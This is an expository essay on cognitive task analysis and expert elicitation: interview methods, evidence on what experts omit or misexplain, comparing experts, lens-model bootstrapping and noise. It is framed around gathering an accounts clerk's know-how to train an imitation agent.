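A good critical decision interview takes practice. Beginners struggle to get a suitable incident out of the expert and may start asking about details before they have a clear timeline. In the 1990s, the US Navy wanted a method its course designers could use without long training. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes the result, a set of three shorter interviews.

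In the first, called the task diagram, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which need difficult judgments. Militello estimates that this takes 20 minutes or less. For the clerk, the steps might be checking the invoice, confirming the payee, getting approval and releasing the payment.

The knowledge audit, which its designers wanted to fit into an hour, asks for short examples of skills such as spotting something unusual, improvising or knowing when not to trust the equipment. For each example, the interviewer asks about cues and strategies, and why a beginner would find it difficult. One fire commander described an explosion in a row of offices. He would search where people were most likely to be, while a novice would follow the training and start at the source. The commander's choice serves the purpose of finding victims, but an observer with the training manual might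 mark it as a personal deviation.

In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario and then answers questions about each major event. The scenario can be as simple as a paper exercise, as long as it is challenging. The interviewer doesn't have to find an incident or reconstruct its timeline, and can give several experts the same case. After the interviews, the analyst lists the difficult parts of the job in a table, with why each is difficult, common errors, and useful cues and strategies.

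To evaluate the methods, Militello recruited 23 graduate students with no experience of this kind of work. Twelve interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians. Experts in those jobs and cognitive psychologists then rated the materials the students produced, without knowing which approach each student had used. After a six-hour workshop, students could get relevant and accurate information about experts' thinking and turn it into training materials.

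This suggests that a developer could learn the lighter methods in a day or so. But accurate material can still be incomplete, and the ratings don't show how much the students missed. Militello and colleagues say that the short examples lack the detail and sense of events unfolding that a critical decision interview often provides. For the clerk's job, it would make sense to use the task diagram and knowledge audit with everyone and save the full interview for cases such as a forged invoice, where a missed cue could be expensive.

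The analysis may well take longer than the interview. If reading and coding takes 15 minutes a page, a transcript of 20 to 30 pages takes five to seven and a half hours, or twice that with a second coder. With two coders and the interview included, one incident would need roughly 12 to 17 hours of the team's time. Language models can do some of the extraction, but someone still has to check it.

### Asking about an ordinary day

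The clerk types her initials on every invoice, but they would probably never come up in an interview about a forged one. The method deliberately leaves out routine work. Klein and MacGregor argue that experts' routine knowledge has become automatic and is hard to learn about by asking, while a completely new problem turns the expert into a novice. They therefore concentrate on unusual cases that still call on experience. People also tend to choose incidents that come to mind easily, which favors vivid or recent ones.

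Focusing on difficult cases excludes most of the material for someone studying habits. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a shorter interview that is closer to what the developer needs. The interviewer starts with the expert's most recent problem, however ordinary, and asks for the goals and steps. After the expert has corrected the timeline, the interviewer asks what information she used, how the case compared with typical ones, whether she consulted any guidance and which forms she had to complete.

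Ordinary-looking behaviour can have an exact purpose. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who would look towards the city centre and count how many floors she could see before the buildings disappeared into fog. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, she concluded that pilots wouldn't be able to take off until after lunch. A recording might show only a glance out of the window, and official procedures probably wouldn't mention the check.

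With a recording of ordinary work, the developer can choose the steps to discuss instead of waiting for the clerk to think of them. These questions adapt the critical decision method for that purpose:

- When did you last do this differently, and what was different about the invoice?
- When did you start doing it, and what had happened?
- Which rule or form requires it?
- Who would notice if you stopped, and when?
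- What would have to change for you to stop?

Suppose the clerk says that she has added her initials since a former manager asked for them, and that nobody has mentioned them in years. No rule requires them, and she can't think of anyone who would notice if they were missing. Her account is a much better reason to remove the initials from the training data than the lack of a purpose for them on the map of the work.

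The clerk might say that the spreadsheet caught a duplicate invoice in March. The developer can then look up that invoice and see whether the accounting system also gave a warning. An answer that mentions a date, a person or a document is useful even if the clerk's memory is poor, because somebody can check it.

The interviewer should also ask about steps whose purpose seems obvious, such as the bank check. If every question is about a step that looks pointless, the clerk will soon feel she has to defend herself. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from a US health research agency, warns that workers may be reluctant to take part when someone might scrutinize their performance. Those who do take part have a motive to find a good reason for everything they did.

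## How complete and accurate experts' accounts are

An honest clerk can still give an incomplete or inaccurate account of her work. She may leave out a step, such as glancing at the letterhead before reading the rest of the invoice, or give a reason for a step that isn't why she took it. A developer can often find the omitted steps in recordings of her work, but can rarely tell from them that a reason is false. Most of the evidence on omissions comes from surgeons describing operations, while most of the evidence on false reasons comes from psychology experiments in which people made quick choices.

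### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to junior doctors who only watched. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and to describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could.

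Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory and could add anything that was missing. Next, a researcher who had reviewed the film asked each surgeon set questions about their decisions. Surgical educators call this kind of interviewing cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that includes the critical decision method. The team used the interviews to list 26 steps and 16 decisions (the paper's text gives 14 decisions, but the printed list has 16), then checked how many of them each surgeon had covered while teaching.

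| Surgeon | Steps named | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to practice, which makes a skill so automatic that experts lose access to parts of it. That is probably part of the explanation. But the list also includes checking that the equipment works and positioning the patient, which a teacher might not bother to explain to someone standing in the room. The researchers asked the surgeons to be thorough to guard against this, but the percentages still don't show which steps the surgeons were unable to describe and which they thought too obvious to mention.

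*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* applied a similar design to a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. The 2014 study's reference list had 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and five decisions. While teaching, three experts left out an average of 71% of the knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to do an action only 13% of the time.

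The cricothyrotomy study also measured how much a structured interview recovers. The surgeons first described the procedure freely, covering an average of 20 of the 46 items. The interviewer's questions raised the average to 31, recovering about 42% of the 26 missing items and leaving 15 missing.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four described it from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments, and one, picked at random, had a structured interview. The unaided surgeons left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the other descriptions, but with only one surgeon interviewed, the effect of the method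 can't be separated from differences between surgeons. Heavy use of the instruments helped surgeons describe the steps more completely, which is a reason to interview the clerk at her own screen.

*Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale and Currie, 2017) cites Clark and colleagues as finding that experts left out almost 70% of the information novices need, but the 70% figure was for decisions. The difference matters to a developer because experts tend to leave out the same things that a recording doesn't show. A film of a colonoscopy shows the surgeon lubricating the scope, whether or not the surgeon mentions it, but not how the surgeon judges how hard to push without causing harm, which is one of the decisions on Sullivan and colleagues' list.

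The three surgical studies are small, with 16 surgeons in total, and some researchers worked on more than one. There is little other evidence from medicine. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, found 80 studies that had used such methods to understand clinical decisions, but only six set out to investigate omission. The surgical studies don't show how much an accounts clerk would leave out.

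### Who writes the reference list

The percentage of steps an expert omits depends on the list of steps used for comparison. In the colonoscopy study, the list came from interviews that a single analyst conducted with the same three surgeons. Sullivan and colleagues looked for an established standard to check it against and found none. They acknowledge that other experts might have produced different results.

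The list was supposed to contain only essential steps, but one entry, passing the scope into the end of the small intestine, is labeled "optional". A surgeon who rarely did this and didn't mention it would score as less complete than a colleague who did it every time out of habit.

For the cricothyrotomy, the researchers recruited three more surgeons to help establish the list, so that the experts weren't scored only against their own interviews. But habits that all the surgeons share could still end up on the list. If everyone at a hospital learned to lay out the instruments in a certain order, that order could be listed as a step, and a visiting surgeon who left it out would seem forgetful. The list would also lack any step that none of the surgeons remembered. Finding out which steps belonged on it would have required comparing patients' outcomes with and without them, which none of these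 studies did.

Morozova and colleagues interviewed four liver transplant surgeons at one hospital and found no contradictions between their accounts. The researchers point out that working in the same place may have given the surgeons similar opinions and techniques, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the accounts are right.

Better interviewing brings out more of what a person does, including habits. If an interviewer's question reminds a clerk that she types her initials into file names, her account becomes more complete, but the developer has one more habit to separate from her intent.

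Experts may fail to mention problems they prevented. The transplant surgeons struggled to give the interviewer specific examples because, they said, they didn't remember cases in which their expertise had helped them avoid complications. Similarly, the clerk may remember the forged invoice that led to six weeks of phone calls but forget the four she rejected within seconds. She would then be least likely to describe the precautions that worked, so the developer should look for rejected invoices in the accounting system rather than wait for her to recall them.

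### Reasons that did not cause the action

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and report that. Their answer is often right, but on this view it is a good guess.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

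In one experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer, as "ocean" and "moon" were for the brand Tide. These pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but hardly any mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

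Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment that is closer to practical work. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked around the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the moving cord had helped. Before the moving cord, some people had seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had found to be useless. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the moving cord had helped at all.

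An expert could make the same mistake about how she learned something. The clerk might say that she telephones suppliers because of a fraud course she attended, when she learned to do it from the colleague at the next desk.

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose most of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They add that they were no better at predicting these influences than people were at reporting them. Still, the experiments show that people easily give false reasons that sound sincere, though a developer can't use the results to estimate what share of a clerk's reasons will be false.

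### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson usually had to compare groups, so they could show that position influenced shoppers in general, but not that a particular shopper's explanation was wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to identify individuals whose explanations were wrong.

Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked for the reasons behind the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give people the face they had turned down. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 of these trials, or 13%. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed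 something, the figure was at most 26%. Overall, people were no more likely to notice the swap when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

Most people then explained why they had chosen the face in their hand. Some named features that only that face had. Others gave a reason that could only apply to the face they had really chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between the two groups.

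People in this experiment were as detailed and confident about choices they hadn't made as about choices they had. An analyst labeling the clerk's transcript may therefore be wrong to trust a detailed, confident answer over a vague one.

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. With this help, people detected the swap 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that people can access their decision processes with help. The result shows that the way an interviewer asks makes a large difference, but noticing the swap shows only that a person remembers her choice. She could still be mistaken about why she made it.

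Some of the apparent blindness may also come from trust in the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which people reported the mismatch more often when the experimenter seemed less reliable. However, Vogel found in a thesis that people still missed false feedback after being told to look for it, so trust can't be the whole explanation.

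### Which reports deserve trust

Ericsson and Simon's explanation for many of these failures is that people can reliably report only what they were paying attention to, while it is fresh. A shopper looking at stockings attends to the knit and the colour, and may never think about which pair is on the right. If she chooses that pair and an interviewer asks why, she has no memory of its position influencing her, so she makes up a reason from what she did notice.

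Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon as typical of polarized views on introspection, but the two pairs differ less on what matters for interviewing an expert. Both expect accurate reports when the real influence on an action is easy to notice and a plausible cause of it. They disagree about why such reports are accurate, which matters less to a developer than knowing when they will be.

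On either view, the clerk's telephone calls are a good subject for an interview. A new account number is conspicuous and an obvious reason to call, and she had to stop what she was doing to pick up the phone. Asking about her initials would be less useful, because she types them without thinking and the trigger may just be the "Save" window opening. The order of her two checks is a similar case. If it depends on which window is open on the left of her screen, she is about as likely to know that as the shoppers were to know what influenced their choice of stockings.

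The critical decision method also limits invention by asking about one real event. The clerk has to give a reason that fits the times, documents and other people involved, and some of these can be used to show that she is wrong. This is a sensible precaution, but the main evidence for it, such as the cues that Klein's colleagues collected from nurses and paramedics, comes from difficult cases in which the expert had noticed something. An expert can also remember exactly what happened and still be wrong about why she did it.

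No experiment in this dispute tested a habit that a professional had built up over ten years. The stocking and face experiments tested quick preferences, with no right answer and nothing at stake. Applying their results to the clerk's initials is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because in both cases people are likely not to notice what influenced them.

A developer can find out how much the clerk's own answer adds by showing the same clip to an accountant from another firm and asking them to guess her reason. If the outsider gives the same reason, the clerk may have guessed too. If the clerk mentions something the outsider couldn't have known, such as a payment that went wrong three years ago, the developer can look it up.

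It also helps to separate two claims in each answer. When the clerk says she waits until three because of the bank's overnight hold, she makes one claim about the bank, which the bank can confirm, and another about her own reasons, which may be false. A mistake in the second claim often doesn't matter for training an agent, because the firm wants the agent to act on what is true of the bank, whatever the clerk's reasons are. Both of the stocking buyers' claims were false, since nobody can prefer one of four identical pairs for its quality. The developer makes a mistake by accepting both claims just because the clerk sounds sure of her own reasons.

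### Whether training on experts' accounts works

Teaching people from experts' accounts shouldn't help much if those accounts are mostly wrong. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 studies, with 327 participants in total, in which novices learned a procedure from material based on cognitive task analysis interviews. It pools four randomized trials comparing trainees' knowledge with that of a conventionally taught group, and four comparing technical performance.

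The results are standardized mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores. The difference was 1.36 for knowledge and 2.06 for technical performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in the new group would score higher than about 91% of conventionally taught trainees on knowledge and about 98% on technical performance. These effects are very large by the standards of educational research.

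The benefits of training based on experts' knowledge may partly reflect better teaching materials. In one trial, the control group read a technical manual while the other group used an interactive website. Edwards and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the website or its content made the difference. However, another trial found that a study day and a multimedia tool worked equally well when both used the experts' knowledge. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, raise a similar objection to earlier studies, which changed both the source of the content and the design of the lessons. The two trials that tested technical performance only in medical students found no benefit. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people need some surgical experience before they can use this kind of detail.

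Even with those doubts, the trials are decent evidence that interviews recover useful knowledge that conventional teaching leaves out, but much weaker evidence that interviews can sort intent from habit. The pooled trials all compared interview-based teaching with conventional teaching. None compared trainees who learned a surgeon's real reasons with trainees who learned invented ones, or removed suspected habits to see whether anything got worse. A trainee who learned to wait until three for the wrong reason would still do well in a test of the procedure. Trainees could also have learned several of their teachers' pointless habits along with the missing decisions, and still have done much better than the comparison group.

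### Interviews led by a language model

Interviews take so much of people's time that firms will want language models to conduct them. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested how much such an interview reveals about a person's choices. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions and then three to five more that depended on their answers. Each person then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, such as how to share money or whether to put a rule before a good outcome.

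Another model, GPT-5, predicted those answers with an accuracy of 0.400 when given the full transcript and 0.392 when given no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 0.407. The study was large enough to rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

Su and colleagues then used a different model to audit 453 wrong predictions and look for the cause. In 85% of them, the auditor found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The predictor had rarely overlooked a useful passage, so a stronger model would probably not have done much better with the same interviews. In a second audit, the model judged the transcripts without seeing anyone's answers. It found relevant evidence for 52% of the person-question pairs, but the option this evidence favoured was the person's real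 choice only 35% of the time.

The follow-up questions raised the predictor's success at identifying people's self-reported personality type from 0.326 to 0.543. In the transcripts, people talked about their fears, values and relationships, which revealed something about their character but seldom showed what they would do in a given situation.

The study concerned personal values, where no answer is correct, and professional skill may well be easier to predict. Participants were also hard to predict because they gave matching answers to two versions of the same trade-off only about a third of the time. The main questions asked for stories about a person's character and life, not about past decisions like those in the dilemmas. But twenty-six participants also answered four fixed questions about real events, including a time they had broken one of their own rules, and these didn't improve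 the predictions either.

There is less evidence about model-led interviews with experts. Johnson's *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study of transport tasks by Van den Bent and colleagues in which AI-led interviews took 10 minutes instead of 35. The resulting maps of the experts' knowledge lacked 20–30% of the concepts that human interviewers had found, and on average 19–32% of the AI-generated content was something the expert had never said. If these second-hand figures are right, the interviewer can introduce omissions and additions even when the expert does not. A developer can at least catch the additions by requiring a quotation from the transcript for every reason, as Su and colleagues did in their audits.

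Their design also suggests a way to test any interview. The developer sets aside 20 of the clerk's recorded invoices, gives the interview transcript to a person or model that hasn't seen them, and asks for a prediction of what she did with each one. Someone else makes the same predictions without the transcript. The set should include awkward invoices, because ordinary ones are easy to predict without the transcript. If the transcript doesn't improve the predictions, the interview has missed the cues that guide her decisions. However, the test can't expose a false reason. If the clerk says she adds her initials because the auditors want them, a reader can correctly predict that she will add them, even if no auditor has ever looked at them.

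The table compares the methods on both failures. Where no study has measured a failure directly, the entry is an inference.

| Method | Leaving things out | Giving a reason that wasn't the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recording alone | Keeps visible actions; loses decisions and most cues | Contains no reasons |
| Describing or teaching the job | Surgeons left out half or more of the explanations and most of the decisions | A general "why" invites a plausible guess |
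| Thinking aloud, without explaining | Misses automatic steps | Lower risk, because nobody asks for reasons |
| Replaying the recording | Reminds the expert of steps she would skip | She may explain what she sees as any viewer would |
| Structured interview | Recovered about 42% of the missing items in the cricothyrotomy study | Real events give the developer facts to check, but the surgical studies didn't test the reasons |
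| Guided description of one choice | Not tested on professional work | People noticed 80% of swapped photographs, against at most 26% in the original experiment |
| Interview led by a language model | Missed 20–30% of concepts, according to Johnson | May add reasons that the expert never gave |
| Predicting unseen cases from the transcript | Reveals missing cues if the cases are varied enough | Can't detect it |

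## Comparing experts with one another

The accounts clerk may be wrong about her own reasons, but the developer can also look at what her colleagues do. They pay similar invoices under the same rules, but each has her own memories and habits. The steps they all take are therefore probably part of the task, and a step that only one clerk takes is probably personal to her. Some algorithms that weight demonstrators by skill make much the same assumption.

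Comparing experts works best when they picked up their habits separately. Suppose 30% of accounts clerks type their initials into file names for no good reason. If five clerks each worked out their own way of filing, the chance that all five have this habit is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so a developer who sees it in all five should look for a purpose. But if all five copied the supervisor who trained them, the chance is about 30%.

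### Counting steps in one office

In this invented example, the developer records five clerks in the same office and counts how many take each step.

| Step | Clerks who take it | What the count suggests | What the developer learns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the bank details | 5 of 5 | Part of the task | It protects the firm from forged invoices |
| Splitting payments above the approval limit | 4 of 5 | Part of the task | It breaks the firm's rules; the fifth clerk sits beside the second approver and never has to wait |
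| Waiting until 3 p.m. to release payments | 2 of 5 | Personal | Only these two clerks use the bank with the 3 p.m. deadline |

The count is right about the bank check but wrong about the other two steps. Four clerks split payments because they share a slow approver. Recording more clerks in this office would probably make the workaround look even more like part of the task. Recording a clerk at a firm with quick approvals would be more informative, and so would the approval limit on the developer's map of the work.

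The wait until three looks like a quirk because the developer has counted clerks who never deal with the bank that has the deadline. Both clerks who use that bank wait, and the other three don't. This could still be a coincidence. If two of the five clerks waited for purely personal reasons, there would be a one-in-ten chance that they were the two who use that bank, because there are ten ways to pick two clerks out of five. A developer who tried ten unrelated ways of dividing the clerks into groups of two and three, such as by desk or by trainer, should expect about one to fit this well by luck. It's much better to start with a difference that ought to matter, such as the bank's terms, than to search for any difference that fits.

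A step can also be rare because one person does it for everyone. If the clerk's colleagues send her their totals and rely on her spreadsheet to catch duplicates, a count of one in five doesn't show whether the office needs the step.

### Pooling accounts into one protocol

Surgeons have worked out a detailed procedure for combining experts' accounts. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that a European and an American surgical society now recommend for building tests of surgeons' skill.

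Two to four experts first watch videos of several surgeons at different hospitals performing the operation. They break the operation into phases and steps, and list the knowledge and skills each step needs. Interviewers use this draft to question a larger group, typically more than 15 surgeons. They ask what is missing, which errors the surgeons have made or seen, and which step matters most for the patient. Two researchers then combine the interviews into one list that keeps every technical variation.

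Next, the surgeons individually rate each item as mandatory, optional or prohibited. In this Delphi process, they see the results and comments from each round before rating again. The recommended threshold is 70% agreement, and a steering committee decides any items still unsettled after the last round. A much larger group, nearly 200 surgeons in one earlier project, then scores the agreed steps for importance and difficulty. The interviews take three to six months and the Delphi rounds about three more, far longer than most firms would spend on invoices.

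The framework came out of a two-day meeting in May 2025, where the societies reconciled their existing methods. It is experienced people's advice on how to reach agreement, and nobody has shown that patients do better when surgeons follow the steps chosen this way. Campioni-Norman and colleagues do recommend, where possible, choosing experts whose patients have had excellent outcomes, which gives the ratings some connection to results.

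One practice a developer can easily borrow from it is keeping the variations until late. If an analyst merges the five clerks' transcripts into a typical routine on the first day, the wait until three will disappear before anyone thinks to sort the clerks by bank.

A rating scale can also help, because experts use it to judge what people should do. The recordings show that four of the five clerks split payments. If those four, asked separately, rate splitting as prohibited, they know it is a workaround, and the developer can leave it out with some confidence. If they rate it as mandatory, their ratings alone reach 80%, which clears the threshold, and every new clerk who followed the protocol would evade the second approver. The raters should therefore include an auditor.

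A quicker option is to bring the experts together. CETE's *Behavioral and Cognitive Strategies* (2019), from a training centre at Ohio State University, describes DACUM, short for Developing A Curriculum. A facilitator spends two or three days with a panel of 7 to 12 expert workers, who produce a chart of the job's duties and tasks. This is a good way to get a first list, but it is less useful for separating habits from the task, because the panel members hear one another's answers. A clerk who waits until three might well stop mentioning her bank's deadline when colleagues who use another bank say they have never heard of it.

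### How many experts to ask

Researchers have rarely studied directly how many experts a protocol needs. Of the 80 clinical studies that Swaby and colleagues reviewed, one set out to answer this question, and one measured how much critical information each further interview added.

A rough calculation suggests that each additional expert should add less than the one before. In the cricothyrotomy study, the average surgeon had named 67% of the 46 listed items by the end of the interview. If each surgeon's omissions were independent of the others', *n* surgeons would together cover 1 − 0.33*ⁿ* of the list. The second surgeon would add 22 percentage points, the third 7 and the fourth 2, for a total of about 99%.

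Real omissions are unlikely to be independent, because much the same things become automatic for every expert. If no surgeon ever mentions ten of the 46 items, interviewing more surgeons can't raise the total above 78%, and the developer needs the recordings to find the missing items.

The experts don't all have to give full interviews. *The Relative Efficiency of Two Strategies For Conducting Cognitive Task Analysis* (Flynn, 2012) compared two ways of using three experts. Six of the US Army's top recruiters were randomly split into two groups, one for each method. In one group, an interviewer questioned all three recruiters, each corrected a summary of their own interview, and the researcher combined the results. In the other, only one recruiter gave an interview, and the other two corrected that recruiter's account.

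| | Three interviews, combined | One interview, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision steps found | 28 | 35 |
| Hours of work | 78.5 | 26 |
| Cost | $5,236 | $1,574 |

The saving is large, and it probably carries over to other jobs, because reading an account takes less time than giving one. The higher number of steps is weaker evidence, because each method was tried only once, with different recruiters, and the recruiter whose account the others reviewed may simply have been good at describing the job. A longer list may also include more of that person's habits. Reviewers who start from a colleague's account might let a harmless quirk stand, so if they don't object to a step, that doesn't mean they do it too. It would make sense for the invoice office to have two or three clerks describe the work separately, so that the developer can compare their accounts, and to have the other clerks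 act as reviewers.

A handful of experts may be enough to collect most of the steps, but they are too few to estimate how common a step is. Even if the five clerks were a random sample of all clerks and all five took a step, the 95% confidence interval for the share of clerks who take it would extend down to 48%. For 15 out of 15, the lower limit rises to 78%. Clerks from the same office aren't a random sample, so it matters more to include people with different trainers, banks and approvers than to reach any particular number.

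### Comparing experts with the outcome

Five clerks can agree and all be wrong, so the developer needs to check their judgments against what happened. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, is a way to do this when an expert makes many judgments from the same kinds of cue.

The researcher collects cases whose outcome is known and asks the expert to judge each one. One regression finds the weights on the cues that best predict the expert's judgments, and a second finds the weights on the same cues that best predict the true outcomes. If the expert relies heavily on a cue that has little weight in the second regression, she is responding to something that doesn't matter, at least for that outcome.

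The lens model equation breaks down how well the judgments match the outcomes:

*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r*ₐ, achievement | The correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes |
| *G*, matching | The correlation between the two regressions' predictions, which is high when the expert weights the cues as the outcome does |
| *R*ₑ, predictability | How well the cues predict the outcome when they have the best weights |
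| *R*ₛ, consistency | How well the cues predict the expert's judgments |
| *C*, the unmodelled part | The correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained |

Suppose the clerk looks at 100 old invoices and estimates what percentage of each total the firm should have refused to pay. The firm already knows the correct percentages. The developer chose the invoices so that three cues vary independently, and put the cues on a common scale.

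| Cue | Weight for the outcome | Weight for the clerk's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| New bank details | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar letterhead | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A suspiciously round total | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Because the cues are unrelated, each *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so *R*ₑ = √0.52 ≈ 0.72 and *R*ₛ = √0.56 ≈ 0.75. To get *G*, the developer multiplies the weights in each row, adds the products and divides by *R*ₑ*R*ₛ, which gives 0.44/0.54 ≈ 0.82. If *C* is zero, her achievement is 0.82 × 0.72 × 0.75 ≈ 0.44.

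The clerk is right about bank details, pays too little attention to letterheads, and distrusts round totals for no reason that shows up in the results. If all five clerks distrusted round totals, the habit would be just as unhelpful, but comparing the clerks only with one another would make it look like part of the task.

The weights are harder to interpret in ordinary work, where cues tend to occur together. If most invoices with new bank details also have an unfamiliar letterhead, many combinations of weights will fit almost equally well, and a difference between two clerks' weights may mean nothing. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of lens model research, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found some overlap between cues in every field study they classified. The developer also has to measure the right outcome. If the outcome covers only overpayments, a clerk who gives weight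 to something that protects the firm from a lawsuit will seem to be wasting her time.

### When a model of the expert beats the expert

The developer can use the clerk's own weights to judge the next 100 invoices without her. Fatigue and distraction no longer affect the judgments, so *R*ₛ becomes 1 and the expected achievement is *G* × *R*ₑ, or about 0.59, compared with the clerk's 0.44. The model counts round totals against an invoice as much as she does, and does better only because it applies her weights consistently. Using the outcome's weights would raise achievement to 0.72.

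Psychologists call this effect bootstrapping, and Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes published early studies of it in 1970 and 1971. Karelaia and Hogarth analysed 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks (the 2008 version of *Determinants of linear judgment* gives 249). The average achievement was 0.55 for the people and 0.64 for the models of them. They calculated the second figure from the equation, and note that only a test on new cases can establish how good a model is.

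Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out laboratory tasks and studies in which people received feedback. Linear models of the judges beat the judges themselves in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07. In Dawes's study of a graduate admissions committee, a model with four cues predicted the faculty's later ratings of students better than the committee had, by 0.06. Among the exceptions were ten clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests and did better than the models of them, by 0.14 to 0.17.

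It isn't clear whether the models help less with experts. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's basic analysis, the gain was 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices. When they corrected for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of the tasks, the gain was larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17).

After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices, but the weights were no closer to the right ones. They found no evidence that telling people the outcomes improved their judgments, though telling them how the cues relate to the outcome did help. Most of these experiments lasted around a hundred trials, so ten years in an office could have a different effect. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a clerk will stop distrusting invoices with round totals just because they keep turning out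 to be fine.

If an agent trained by behavioural cloning always takes the most probable action under its policy, it will drop the clerk's occasional slips and keep her steady habits, good and bad, much as a model of the judge does. This is an analogy, because the lens model studies concerned single judgments based on a list of cues, while an agent has to carry out long sequences of actions.

The model may also discard some of the expert's knowledge. Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices, which suggests that the experts were using cues the researchers hadn't listed, or combining cues in ways a simple weighted sum can't represent. The models also had a smaller advantage when people had to find the cues themselves, as a clerk does, instead of receiving them from an experimenter. The developer can look for this knowledge by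 asking the clerk about the ten invoices on which she and her model differ most. If she rates one as far more suspicious than her own weights predict, she may have made a mistake, or she may have heard that the supplier's accountant had just been arrested.

### Strictness, personal patterns and bad days

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, divide the disagreement between experts into parts that call for different treatment. Some people are stricter than others about everything, which is a difference of level. Some respond in their own way to certain kinds of case, and do so every time, which is a stable pattern. And anyone may judge the same case differently on another day, which is occasion noise. Measured as variances, the parts add up:

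total² = level² + stable pattern² + occasion²

To measure them, the developer can have all five clerks estimate the overpayment on the same 40 invoices twice, a few weeks apart. Differences between a clerk's two estimates for the same invoice show occasion noise. Differences between the clerks' overall averages show level noise, and most of the remaining variation is stable pattern noise. If the standard deviations were 6 percentage points for level, 10 for pattern and 8 for occasion, the total would be √(6² + 10² + 8²), or about 14, and stable patterns would account for half of the variance.

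Occasion noise is the easiest to deal with, because nobody intends it and an agent has no reason to copy it. How strict to be is the firm's decision. The lens model doesn't detect differences in level, because adding 15 points to all of a clerk's estimates doesn't change their correlation with the outcome.

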